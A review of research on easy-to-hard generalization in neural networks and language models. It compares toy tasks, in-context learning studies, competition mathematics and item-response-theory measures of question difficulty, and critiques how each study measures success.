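Sudoku is another task where the input size stays fixed. Tran and colleagues trained a small recurrent model on grids with 20% of the cells masked. With standard training, it solved 95.5% of grids with 30% masked, 78% with 40% and 32% with 50%. Doubling the computation at test time raised the last figure by only 0.3 points, whereas extra passes are decisive when a maze gets larger.

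### Arithmetic with a known training history

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) apply the same kind of control in a setting closer to language models. They trained a transformer with 100 million parameters from random weights on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. They call this stage pretraining, although it used no other text.

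A program generates each problem from a graph of quantities, in which an arrow means that one quantity depends on another. Difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations, counted as the number of arrows. Zhang and colleagues call this depth, but in this report's terms it is a step count.

The model trained on problems with two to ten operations. The tests covered that range, a middle range of 11 to 14 and a hard range of 15 to 20. A solution counted only if every intermediate step and the final answer were correct. The main score, pass@128, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 128 attempts. A model can score well on this measure without being reliable, since one that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once.

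Even by this score, accuracy fell sharply outside the training range. It was close to 100% within that range, above zero from 11 to 14 operations and near zero from 15 to 20. Occasional slips don't explain the failures at 15 to 20 operations, because the model almost always failed all 128 attempts at a problem.

Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. They used about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on the hard range as well, although the model had never seen problems that long. Training on problems within the original range improved single-attempt accuracy there but not pass@128. When the model trained on problems with 17 to 20 operations, its reward stagnated, presumably because it generated too few correct solutions to learn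 from. Transfer therefore depended on training with problems slightly harder than those the model could already solve.

The result also depended on the pretraining data. Models pretrained on more of the longest problems did better both before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped most when these problems made up a modest share of the pretraining data. At a 20% share, it added more than 22 points on the hard range.

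Other experiments varied the pretraining problems set in schools, while pretraining also included plenty of problems of every length set in zoos. In one version, the only school problems in pretraining had two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal parts zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations. The model learned to solve long school problems, even those with 20 operations, when school problems made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

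The length of the pretraining problems mattered as well as their number. When 1% of pretraining consisted of two-operation school problems and reinforcement learning used only zoo problems, little skill transferred to school problems. When school problems made up just 0.1% of pretraining but ranged from two to 20 operations, the model improved substantially on them after the same reinforcement learning. A tenth as many examples helped more because some of them were long, much as Henry and colleagues' bound would suggest. The model had already seen long school problems in the second case, so its improvement is not easy-to-hard generalization, but it shows that a small amount of earlier exposure can change the outcome.

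### Repeating a block to go deeper

Zhang and colleagues' transformer has a fixed number of layers. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) instead tests a transformer that repeats a single block, as the maze networks do, on three yes-or-no tasks. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on each.

In the graph task, the model decides whether a path connects two points. A mask lets each point receive information only from its neighbours, so a path of eight links needs at least eight passes. In the logic task, it evaluates nested expressions such as "not (true and (false or true))". In the family task, it reads shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", mixed with irrelevant ones, and judges a claim about how two people are related.

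| Task | Longest in training | Test | Increase | Accuracy with enough passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph paths | 5 links | 8 links | 1.6 times | 100% |
| Graph paths | 5 links | 10 links | 2 times | About 50% |
| Nested logic | 8 levels | 14 levels | 1.75 times | Over 90% |
| Family relations | 5 links | 7 links | 1.4 times | About 66% |

The smallest increase in the table, on family relations, gave one of the worst results. Chen attributes the steady decline on that task to compounding. On the graph task, performance drops abruptly instead. A wider version of the model, trained on the same paths, solved 84% of 10-link problems, but no version solved 12-link ones.

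The effect of architecture depends on the task. On the graph task, a standard transformer with four times as many parameters as the recurrent model scored 77% on six-link paths and fell to chance on eight-link paths, which the recurrent model solved perfectly. On nested logic, a standard transformer averaged 97% beyond the training range, compared with 95% for the recurrent model, but it had over six times as many parameters. An experimenter who used only one of these tasks would therefore conclude either that repeating a block is essential (graph) or that it adds little (logic).

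Accuracy also depends on which answers are scored during training. Chen normally scored only the answer after the final pass. Scoring the answers after earlier passes as well, as is common for such networks, reduced accuracy on 10-link paths from 84% to chance. These models also scored 65% to 70% on 12-link paths after a single pass, when information could have travelled only one link. They were probably guessing from clues such as how densely connected the graph was. Accuracy above chance on a hard problem therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the method.

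More passes can also make results worse, which is known as overthinking. The standard chess network of Tran and colleagues peaked at 81% after 30 passes and was below 1% by the fiftieth. Of two methods used by Bansal and colleagues, training from half-finished solutions prevented this, but giving the network the problem again at every pass did not. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that repeated transformers can combine longer chains of facts when they make more passes, but only up to a point, and that supplying the input again does not remove the limit. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds a similar limit on a graph task, where additional computation helps only within a finite range of extra depth.

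The best way to avoid overthinking depends on the problem. A maze solver can safely settle on an answer. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that this is the wrong aim for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that updates by a fixed rule, because the model has to change the grid at every step.

### What control makes possible

Knowing that a problem is longer or deeper than the easy examples is therefore not enough to predict failure, even when human ratings of difficulty aren't involved. A longer or deeper problem can require information from further away, more passes, more choices between plausible options, or a rule that the easy examples never required.

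Training from scratch can show which of these is responsible. Knutson and colleagues could add loops to a maze while keeping its size fixed, and Zhang and colleagues could raise the share of school problems from 0.1% to 1% and see transfer appear. Nobody can run the second experiment on an existing language model, because its pretraining text is fixed and usually not known in detail.

A network trained only on mazes has no other knowledge to use when it encounters a loop, whereas a language model may have been trained on several descriptions of how to search a maze. Chen kept the repeated block below one million parameters to exclude the effects of large-scale pretraining, and leaves open whether the design would work at a much larger scale. The chess experiments define difficulty most like the language-model studies do, but their networks were not trained on any text about chess.

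## Fine-tuning studies that sort questions by human ratings

Experiments on pretrained language models have given much more optimistic results, mainly in a paper by Hase and colleagues. They tested how well models answer hard questions after seeing a few easy ones with their answers. The models date from 2023 and are weak by today's standards, but the paper gives enough detail to compare the definition of difficulty with other possible explanations.

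### Four datasets and seven measures

The questions come from four public datasets. For each dataset, Hase and colleagues chose which questions counted as easy and which as hard, and left out those in between.

| Dataset | Questions | Measure | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | US school science, multiple choice | School grade | 3–5 | 8 |
| ARC | The same | Expert rating | 1 | 3 |
| ARC | The same | Thinking skill | 1–2 | 4–5 |
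| MMLU | Mathematics, computing and three sciences, multiple choice | School level | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no trivia | Facts to combine | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Steps in the solution | 2–3 | 6–11 |

The thinking-skill scale comes from educational psychology and runs from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument. Three further measures apply to more than one dataset. They are the number of words in the question, the number of characters in the answer, and a loss-based measure, which rates a question as harder when four smaller models give less probability to the right answer. On each of these three measures, the bottom 30% of questions counted as easy and the top 30% as hard.

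Together, the seven measures cover human-rated, structural and model-derived difficulty with the same pretrained model.

That model is mostly Llama-2-70b, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model. Hase and colleagues use "finetuning" for three procedures. In-context learning, which produced the headline results, puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A linear probe is a simple classifier that picks an answer from the model's internal state. QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights inside the model. The probe and QLoRA used 160 examples each, and every experiment ran with five random draws of training examples.

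### A yardstick relative to hard training

Hase and colleagues measure success by the Supervision Gap Recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (Easy − Zero-shot) / (Hard − Zero-shot).

All three terms are accuracies on the hard test questions. "Easy" is the accuracy after training on easy questions, "Hard" after training on hard ones, and "Zero-shot" with no training examples. An SGR of 100% means easy data helped as much as hard data, and 0% means it did not help.

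A model that scores 30% zero-shot, 38% after easy training and 40% after hard training has an SGR of 80%, because easy training produces 8 of the 10 points gained from hard training. A toy-task study would report the 38% and call it a failure.

Something close to this happened with the smallest Llama model (seven billion parameters). On college questions it scored 31.2% zero-shot, 35.8% with high-school examples and 35.4% with college examples. Its SGR is about 110%, although guessing would score 25%.

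The ratio is useful to a supervisor deciding whether to pay for hard labels. It also removes much of the effect of compounding, because a model trained on long problems has to get as many steps right as one trained on short problems. But it becomes unstable when training on hard examples adds little accuracy. Ten college examples raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70b on college questions from 48.3% to 53.6%, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy changes SGR by 19 points.

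### Recovery by kind of difficulty

According to the paper's summary, easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. The table gives the recovery for Llama-2-70b with in-context learning. The figures for the two length measures and the loss-based measure were calculated from accuracies in the paper's appendix, and the others are the paper's own estimates.

| Measure | Kind | ARC | MMLU | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
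|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grade or level | Human-rated | 96% | 97% | – | – |
| Expert rating | Human-rated | 98% | – | – | – |
| Thinking skill | Human-rated | 100% | – | – | – |
| Steps or facts | Structural | – | – | 72% | 79% |
| Question length | Structural | 67% | 69% | 43% | – |
| Answer length | Structural | 71% | 72% | – | – |
| Loss-based | Model-derived | 81% | 116% | 70% | – |

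Recovery was higher on every human rating than on any structural measure. The cleanest comparison is on ARC, where the dataset, model and training method stay the same and only the sorting changes. Recovery on ARC was at least 96% when questions were sorted by human ratings and about 70% when they were sorted by length. This is consistent with the definition of difficulty making a difference.

However, the effect is small in absolute terms. On long ARC questions, the model scored 87.3% with short examples in its prompt and 89.6% with long ones. By contrast, the feed-forward networks of Bansal and colleagues went from nearly perfect to 0% as their problems grew. Length also differs in meaning between the two studies, because a long ARC question has more text to read but doesn't necessarily need a longer calculation.

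Step count is closer to what toy studies vary. Llama-2-70b solved 23.7% of long GSM8K problems with short problems in its prompt and 28.2% with long ones. On short problems, it solved 68.3% with short examples and 62.3% with long ones. These opposite effects average out, which is why Hase and colleagues found that easy and hard examples worked equally well over GSM8K as a whole. When they trained weights with QLoRA instead of prompting, recovery on GSM8K fell to about 50%.

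Errors compounding across steps explain most of the low scores on long problems. If the short problems average 2.5 steps and the long ones seven, the implied per-step accuracy with long examples is about 0.83 on both. With short examples, it is 0.86 on short problems and 0.81 on long ones. Short examples therefore seem to leave the model slightly less reliable per step on long problems, which compounding doesn't explain. The estimate is rough, since the test had only 333 long problems.

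Hase described the result similarly in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, saying that the gap "grows a bit", with some caveats, when models train on short reasoning problems to solve longer ones. Hase and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yao Fu and others, which similarly found that GPT-3 models did better on GSM8K and StrategyQA when the examples in the prompt had more steps.

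None of these differences is precise. The 95% interval around the recovery is ±10 points for school grade on ARC, but ±59 for MMLU, ±60 for GSM8K and ±93 for StrategyQA, so the StrategyQA result is compatible with no recovery. None of the datasets has both a school grade and a step count, so the study cannot compare those two measures on the same questions.

The loss-based results show that a fairly high SGR can accompany a large gap in accuracy. On the StrategyQA questions that smaller models found hardest, Llama-2-70b scored 26.9% zero-shot, well below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because it shared their mistakes. Easy examples raised this to 66.6% and hard examples to 83.6%. The SGR was therefore 70%, but using easy examples instead of hard ones lowered accuracy by 17 points, far more than on any other measure of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues, who sort questions by item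 response theory, are less optimistic about transfer between difficulty levels.

### How far apart easy and hard were

Easy-to-hard generalization may have worked well on the human-rated sets because their easy and hard questions were close in difficulty. Liu and colleagues measure distance as the ratio of the success rate on easier problems to the rate on harder ones, which allows a rough comparison. With easy examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b answered 93.7% of the easy-grade ARC questions correctly and 89.7% of the eighth-grade ones, a ratio of 1.04. The ratio was 1.08 between high-school and college questions, 1.14 on StrategyQA and 2.9 on GSM8K. Lucky guesses pull the first three ratios towards one, but not by enough to explain how far they are below the GSM8K ratio.

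Eighth-grade science was barely harder for the model than third-grade science. This is partly because exams have to rank the students who take them, as Hase explained on AXRP, so every grade gets some easy questions and some hard ones, and the grades overlap. By contrast, GSM8K's long problems were much harder for the model than its short ones. The paper's tests of human-rated and structural difficulty therefore differ in the size of the gap between easy and hard questions, as well as in how they define difficulty.

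Hase and colleagues widened the gap between examples and test questions by keeping the college test and taking examples from lower grades. Llama-2-70b scored 48.3% zero-shot and 53.6% with college examples. It scored 53.5% with high-school examples, 52.2% with 8th-grade examples and 51.3% with 3rd-grade examples. The 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain from college examples, and the 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%. The researchers take this as a sign that transfer may weaken once the gap is large enough.

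This is weak evidence, because the fall from 74% to 57% corresponds to 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, or about five of the 603 college questions. The step from high school to 8th grade also changes the dataset, since the college and high-school questions come from MMLU and the lower-grade questions from ARC. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B showed a similar decline, recovering about 80% from 8th-grade examples and 64% from 3rd-grade ones. But the two other large models in the test, the chat version of Llama-2-70b and Alibaba's Qwen-72B, recovered more than 80% from 3rd-grade examples.

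### What the easy examples contribute

Hase and colleagues attribute their results mainly to pretraining. They argue that a few easy examples elicit knowledge Llama-2-70b already had, for both easy and hard questions, and do not conclude that the examples teach new skills. Hase told AXRP that the pretraining data must have included hard problems, and that a model could learn general principles as well as separate facts from many biology textbooks. Easy biology questions would then signal that the task is biology and that the answers should be correct.

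To test how specific the cue has to be, the researchers replaced the school questions with trivial ones in the same multiple-choice format, such as which tool washes dishes or what colour the sky is on a sunny day. On college questions, Llama-2-70b scored 48.8% zero-shot, 52.7% with trivial examples, 54.0% with high-school examples and 53.6% with college examples.

Hase and colleagues conclude that format alone doesn't explain the effect, because scores varied with the difficulty of the examples while the format stayed the same. But across two models and two datasets, the trivial examples produced 55% to 75% of the gain from easy ones. In the interview, Hase put the trivial examples' share of the gain at around half and attributed the rest to signalling the subject.

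The same results make a high SGR less impressive. Trivial questions about dishes and the sky recovered 81% of the gap on college science, which is unlikely to reflect a transfer of scientific skill. The 3rd-grade science questions recovered only 57%, although the two runs had slightly different zero-shot scores. If distance in difficulty caused the decline from 8th to 3rd grade, the trivial questions should have recovered even less.

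The StrategyQA results show how the ratio can lose its useful meaning. Without written reasoning, Llama-2-70b scored 60.9% zero-shot, 67.5% with easy examples and 61.0% with hard ones. Easy examples added 6.6 points and hard examples added 0.1, which gives an SGR of 6,600%. This shows only that the hard-trained score was not an upper limit on accuracy here.

If easy examples work mainly as a cue, the accuracy of their labels should matter more than their difficulty. The paper's results on label errors fit this. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, and trained linear probes on MMLU questions with some labels deliberately wrong. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, easy data gave better results on college questions than hard data did. In a separate experiment, they assumed hard labels cost twice as much, and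 easy data more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions for the same budget.

Hase and colleagues argue that their results don't conflict with the toy studies, because they report performance relative to zero-shot and hard-trained models, whereas work such as that of Dziri and colleagues reports whether models solve longer problems at all. This explanation is right about GSM8K, where a recovery of 79% and a failure rate of 76% describe the same experiment. It doesn't cover ARC, where the model got about 90% of the hard questions right, a high score in absolute terms too. The ARC result has to be explained by knowledge from pretraining, as the zero-shot score of 85.9% on the whole dataset suggests.

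Hase also said in the AXRP interview that the pretraining explanation has a limit. If a model is already competent at a task, a little supervision may be enough to direct it. If the task is new to the model, the situation resembles older experiments in which the training data lacked what the test required, and neural networks often failed those tests. A 2023 OpenAI paper by Collin Burns and others includes a similar easy-to-hard test in its appendix, using a model-derived measure of difficulty, and Hase said its results were also quite positive.

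### Competition mathematics

Failures of transfer are easier to see on a test where models do badly. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems in five difficulty levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. Their models were versions of Llemma, a language model with additional pretraining on mathematics.

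They first trained generators, models that write solutions. The larger one, with 34 billion parameters, solved 32.2% of the test problems after training on levels 1 to 3 and 35.4% after training on all five. Those scores cover every level. For the smaller model, with seven billion parameters, Sun and colleagues also report the levels separately:

| Training problems | Accuracy on levels 1–3 | Accuracy on levels 4–5 |
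|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The additional training problems helped only on the easy levels. On the hard levels, training on easy problems did as well as full training, since the difference of 1.2 points amounts to about three problems. This is complete success relative to full training, but in absolute terms the model still failed on 85% of the hard problems. Success was even rarer on programming problems. After training on introductory problems, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote fully correct programs for 1% of the competition-level problems, and training on all levels raised this only to 2%.

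Sun and colleagues then used levels 1 to 3 to train evaluators, models that judge each step of a solution as well as the final answer. At test time, the generator produced many solutions to each problem, and they weighted each solution's vote on the answer by the evaluator's score. This beat a simple majority vote, by more on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger generator reached 52.5% on the full test, although people had supervised only the easy levels.

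They conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do. The method relies on the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. The conclusion is plausible, since the steps of a hard problem may be no harder to check than those of an easy one. But the evidence is indirect, because the main comparison is with majority voting. Measuring how much of the possible benefit the easy-trained evaluator delivers would require comparing it with one trained on hard problems.

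The evaluators were less helpful for improving a generator's own skill. Sun and colleagues trained the smaller generator with reinforcement learning on problems from all levels, using an evaluator trained on easy problems to provide rewards. The generator's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5.

### When hard training is worse than easy training

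Sun and colleagues decided against using SGR because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on all of them. In one of their experiments, a generator that solved 12.2% of hard problems was trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Its score on hard problems rose to 14.1% after training on easy problems but fell to 9.2% after training on hard ones. The SGR's denominator is negative in this case, so the improvement from easy problems would produce a negative SGR.

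In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) found a similar pattern in small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). They first trained the models briefly on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning. For each MATH problem, a model wrote four solutions, and the training favoured those that scored above the average of the four. One set of runs used problems from levels 1 to 3, and the other used all five levels.

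| Model | Test level | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4 | 29.0% | 24.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 5 | 14.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | 4 | 38.1% | 36.7% |

The runs on levels 1 to 3 needed about 45% as many training steps. Their smaller training set did not explain their advantage. When Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on an equally small random sample from all five levels, it did worse than with the full set.

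Yadav and colleagues argue that small models rarely solve a hard problem even once in four attempts, so the reward provides little information and adds noise. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that reward stagnated on problems with 17 to 20 operations. If this explanation is right, training on easy problems works better because a weak model learns little from hard ones, and the result is little evidence about whether skill on easy problems extends to hard ones. Yadav and colleagues expect the trend to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

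The study is also a limited test of easy-to-hard generalization because it has no model trained on hard problems alone, and the paper doesn't report whether the first round of training excluded levels 4 and 5. If it didn't, the "easy" models had already been trained on some hard solutions.

Training on an even easier dataset gave mixed results. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 44.6% of the MATH problems with numerical answers, compared with 39.4% after training on levels 1 to 3 of MATH itself. The smallest model solved fewer after training on GSM8K (16.3%) than after training on the MATH levels (22.1%). The GSM8K and MATH runs also differed in learning rate and number of passes through the data, so problem difficulty may not be the cause of these differences.

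### Questions with known answers

All the language models in these studies were trained on text that the experimenters did not control. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that this text included their test questions, in which case a model might be repeating memorized answers to hard questions. They suspected that Qwen-72B had trained on StrategyQA data with written reasoning, because it scored 55.7% zero-shot on the hard StrategyQA questions, then 85.1% with easy examples and 84.9% with hard ones. Llama-2-70b scored 65.7% with easy examples and 67.1% with hard ones.

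Qwen's SGR on those questions is about 100%, so memorization can produce the same score as perfect transfer. Even an easy example is enough if it prompts the model to recall the dataset. Hase and colleagues recommend testing with private questions or questions written after the model's pretraining cutoff.

Using private questions would not remove a second limit. Researchers need to know the answers to score a model on hard questions, so these datasets contain only questions that people can already answer reliably. Much of the relevant knowledge is therefore probably in textbooks and on websites, where a model can learn it during pretraining. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot answer with any amount of effort, such as unsolved problems in science. Supervisors would most need to rely on easy data for those questions, which are also the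 ones whose answers a model is least likely to have learned already.

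## How far step counts, human ratings and model errors agree

The definition of difficulty can explain why toy experiments and language-model studies disagree only if structural difficulty and human ratings rank problems differently. If the problems with the longest solutions were also the ones people find hardest, the choice of measure would matter little. Hase and colleagues found low correlations among the measures in their study, and several later papers examine the question in more detail. Most of them use the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put problems in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

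### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues made the largest comparison, using model errors as the reference. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that tested thousands of open models on the same benchmarks.

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 |
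| MATH | Competition problems, hardest level only | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks that language models find difficult | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries, with questions about them | 756 | 4,433 |

For each dataset they fitted the one-parameter formula of item response theory, P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)), to the table of right and wrong answers. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

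ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β.

A model's ability θ minus a question's difficulty β is therefore the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A model answers correctly 73% of the time when this difference is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 12% when it is −2. Nobody knows θ or β in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit the observed answers.

The formula uses less of the data than one might expect. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the probability of all the answers together is the sum, over every model and every question, of

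r(θ − β) − ln(1 + e^(θ − β)).

The answers affect this sum only through the number of questions each model got right and the number of models that got each question right. If every model attempts every question, the difficulty ranking therefore matches the ranking by failure rate. Two questions that the same number of models solved then receive the same difficulty, even if strong models solved one and weak models the other.

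Kordi and colleagues also tried formulas with more parameters, such as one for lucky guesses, but the estimates were unstable. One version placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. The simple formula was very stable. When they refitted it with a random quarter of the models, the new order correlated with the original at 0.998 or higher. Two newer Qwen3 models that were not in the original pool also became less accurate as the estimated difficulty rose. These results are good evidence that the order depends little on which leaderboard models they used, although much stronger models could still fail on different questions.

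### Step counts, school grades and model errors

On GSM8K, the number of steps in the solution correlates with model-derived difficulty at 0.49. Because errors compound over steps, some correlation would appear even if every step were equally easy. If both measures followed bell curves, this correlation would mean that about half of the 30% of problems with the most steps were also among the hardest 30% for models, and about one in nine were among the easiest 30%.

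On MATH the correlation with step count is −0.08, but the leaderboard used only problems from the highest of MATH's five difficulty levels. A problem with a short solution gets into that level only if something else makes it hard, which would tend to hide any effect of step count. The correlation therefore doesn't show that steps stop mattering in harder mathematics.

School grade is a poor guide to model errors. On ARC, grade and the other human measures have only weak positive correlations with model-derived difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, most of the measures that Kordi and colleagues tried are either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with model-derived difficulty. In their plot, questions from each grade are spread almost evenly from the easiest for models to the hardest.

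Grade level and model difficulty can rank individual questions very differently. One ARC question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river is in the easiest tenth for models.

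Some questions may be hard for models because a wrong option matches a likely mistake. A high-school statistics question, also in the hardest tenth, asks for the smallest sample that gives a poll a 2.5% margin of error. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, so the sample has to be 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. A student would learn the method in school, but a model that uses it can still get the question wrong by rounding down.

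The correlation between length and difficulty varies across benchmarks. Longer questions are harder for models on BBH (correlation 0.42), and problems with longer answers are harder on MATH (0.56). But the correlation with answer length is −0.28 on MMLU-Pro and also negative on MuSR. Calling all of these measures "structural difficulty" is misleading, because the length of a multiple-choice option is weak evidence of how much work the question takes.

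### Training on one tenth of the questions

Kordi and colleagues then sorted each dataset by model-derived difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. A bin holds about 1,200 questions on MMLU-Pro, 117 on ARC and 76 on MuSR. They fine-tuned a model on one bin for five passes, adjusting all its weights, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin, with seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The score for each combination is the change from the model's zero-shot accuracy.

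Training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro helped Qwen2.5 14B on neighbouring bins, but the benefit quickly faded on the harder half. Across the datasets, gains were largest when the training and test bins were close in difficulty, and accuracy sometimes fell below zero-shot when they were far apart. On BBH, models trained on the hardest questions also became worse at easy ones.

On ARC, almost no combination of bins changed accuracy, but on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 models showed moderate transfer across difficulty levels, while Llama models showed none for most bins. This difference between model families counts against any explanation based only on the definition of difficulty, because the questions, their order and the training method were the same for both. The models' earlier training presumably explains some of the difference.

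### Whether human ratings inflated earlier results

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, including those by Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. They argue that human ratings don't properly separate questions that are easy for models from those that are hard. They also point to their own finer difficulty bins and wider range of benchmarks.

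The argument about overlap is convincing, since Llama-2-70b did barely worse on eighth-grade science than on science from the lower grades. But it is as much about how far apart the easy and hard groups are as about how difficulty is defined. For a given number of groups, sorting questions by failure rate makes the gap in model accuracy between the easiest and hardest groups as large as possible, and using ten groups instead of two or three widens it further. A human rating that separated questions equally well might give the same result.

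Kordi and colleagues also measure generalization differently. They leave out every case in which the training and test bins are the same, because the model would be tested on questions it had trained on. They did not split the bins into separate training and test halves, so their results lack the hard-trained comparison within a bin that is needed to calculate SGR. If training on the easiest bin adds one percentage point on the hardest, the SGR could be 100% or 10%, depending on whether training on other questions from the hardest bin would add one point or ten.

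The closest substitute for training on the hardest questions is training on the second-hardest bin. On ARC, even that produced almost no gain on the hardest questions, so the ARC result shows that fine-tuning added little, not that easy questions were worse training data than hard ones. Easy data seems to compare less favourably on other datasets. The overall pattern suggests that gains on a hard bin are larger after training on neighbouring bins than after training on the easiest questions. If so, easy data recovers only part of the benefit of hard data.

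Scores below zero-shot are also ambiguous, because fine-tuning can damage a model however difficult the examples are. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model considerably worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by language models. They also limited each answer to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, which could cut off a long solution that was correct up to that point.

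A study that isolated the effect of the difficulty measure would sort the same questions by school grade and by model errors, using the same number of bins and scoring generalization the same way. Hase and colleagues came closest to this. When they sorted questions by smaller models' loss instead of by grade, recovery fell on ARC but rose on MMLU, so switching to a model-derived measure doesn't reliably lower the estimate. The claim that human ratings inflated earlier results is plausible but unconfirmed.

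### Work and depth in terminal tasks

School questions rarely come with separate counts of how many operations they need and how many of those must be done in sequence. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, estimate both for tasks in which an AI agent types commands into a terminal, for example to configure a service or debug a program. In each turn the agent sends a batch of commands, reads the output and decides what to do next.

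Work is the number of operations the task needs, estimated from the number of lines in a reference solution. This is close to a step count. Depth is the number of turns the agent must take in sequence because it has to read each output before it can choose its next commands. Depth is narrower than the longest chain of dependent steps, since an agent that can foresee such a chain can write a script to run it all in one turn.

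Huang and colleagues estimated a task's depth as the smallest turn limit at which either of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, completed it. They told the agent its limit and stopped it there, using limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns with up to two runs at each. They checked the method on artificial tasks with a limit of three turns. Both models always completed ten independent steps, and both completed a chain of ten dependent steps when they could read all the instructions from the start. Neither model could complete six steps when it needed each answer to decrypt the next instruction.

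Of the six existing datasets examined, only Terminal-Bench 2.0 is described as having difficulty labels written by people. Each task's author rated it easy, medium or hard. On the 37 tasks with a depth estimate, the ratings correlate with depth at +0.55 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.75) when work is held fixed, and with work at +0.16 (interval includes zero) when depth is held fixed. Both correlations use the tasks' ranks on all three measures, and holding a measure fixed removes the part of the relationship that it could account for. In the full sample of 39 tasks, nine of the 11 rated hard needed more than one turn, compared with eight of the other 28.

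For these tasks, people's idea of difficulty matches one kind of structural difficulty fairly well. The authors seem to judge difficulty less by the number of independent commands than by whether the result of one step must be known before choosing the next.

Models also do worse on deeper tasks. With work held fixed, depth correlates with other models' pass rates at −0.49 on Terminal-Bench, and at −0.31 on the 105 tasks in the combined sample of Terminal-Bench and TerminalWorld-Verified, a human-reviewed set. On 52 new tasks that Huang and colleagues built to be deep, the correlation is −0.29. However, depth alone may not be enough to lower pass rates. When Huang and colleagues divided the 105 tasks into four groups, only those with both high depth and high work had clearly lower pass rates.

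The link with ratings rests on only 37 tasks. At least half need a single turn, so the comparison is mainly between one turn and a few. Tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never completed have no depth estimate, which excludes some of the hardest. If a model often fails a task for reasons unrelated to depth, it may also fail both runs at a limit that would have been enough, making the task look deeper than it is. Huang and colleagues recognise that this could create some of the correlation with pass rates. It is less of a problem for the correlation with the authors' ratings, because no model produced those ratings.

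### Ratings of competition problems

The agreement is weaker in mathematics. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 35 language models on 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. Its problems are rated on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an organisation for competition mathematics. The models' average accuracy at each level correlated with the rating at −0.52, so accuracy tended to fall as the rating rose.

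That figure is less informative than it looks because it comes from ranking only ten levels, and with ten points a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison of individual problems uses far more data, and it finds a correlation of 0.34 between the ratings and model-derived difficulty. Those ratings may not be purely human, since researchers have used language models to apply the Art of Problem Solving scale automatically, and DeepMath's ratings probably come from that process.

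Li and colleagues prefer item response theory to a simple failure rate because it can account for which models solved a problem. In their example, 13 of the 35 models solved each of two problems, but the estimated difficulties were 0.60 and 0.78. However, they also use the one-parameter formula, which gives equal difficulty to problems that the same number of test-takers solve. The difference in their example probably comes from the 400 simulated test-takers they added to the 35 real ones. The choice hardly matters in practice, because the simple failure rate also has a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings.

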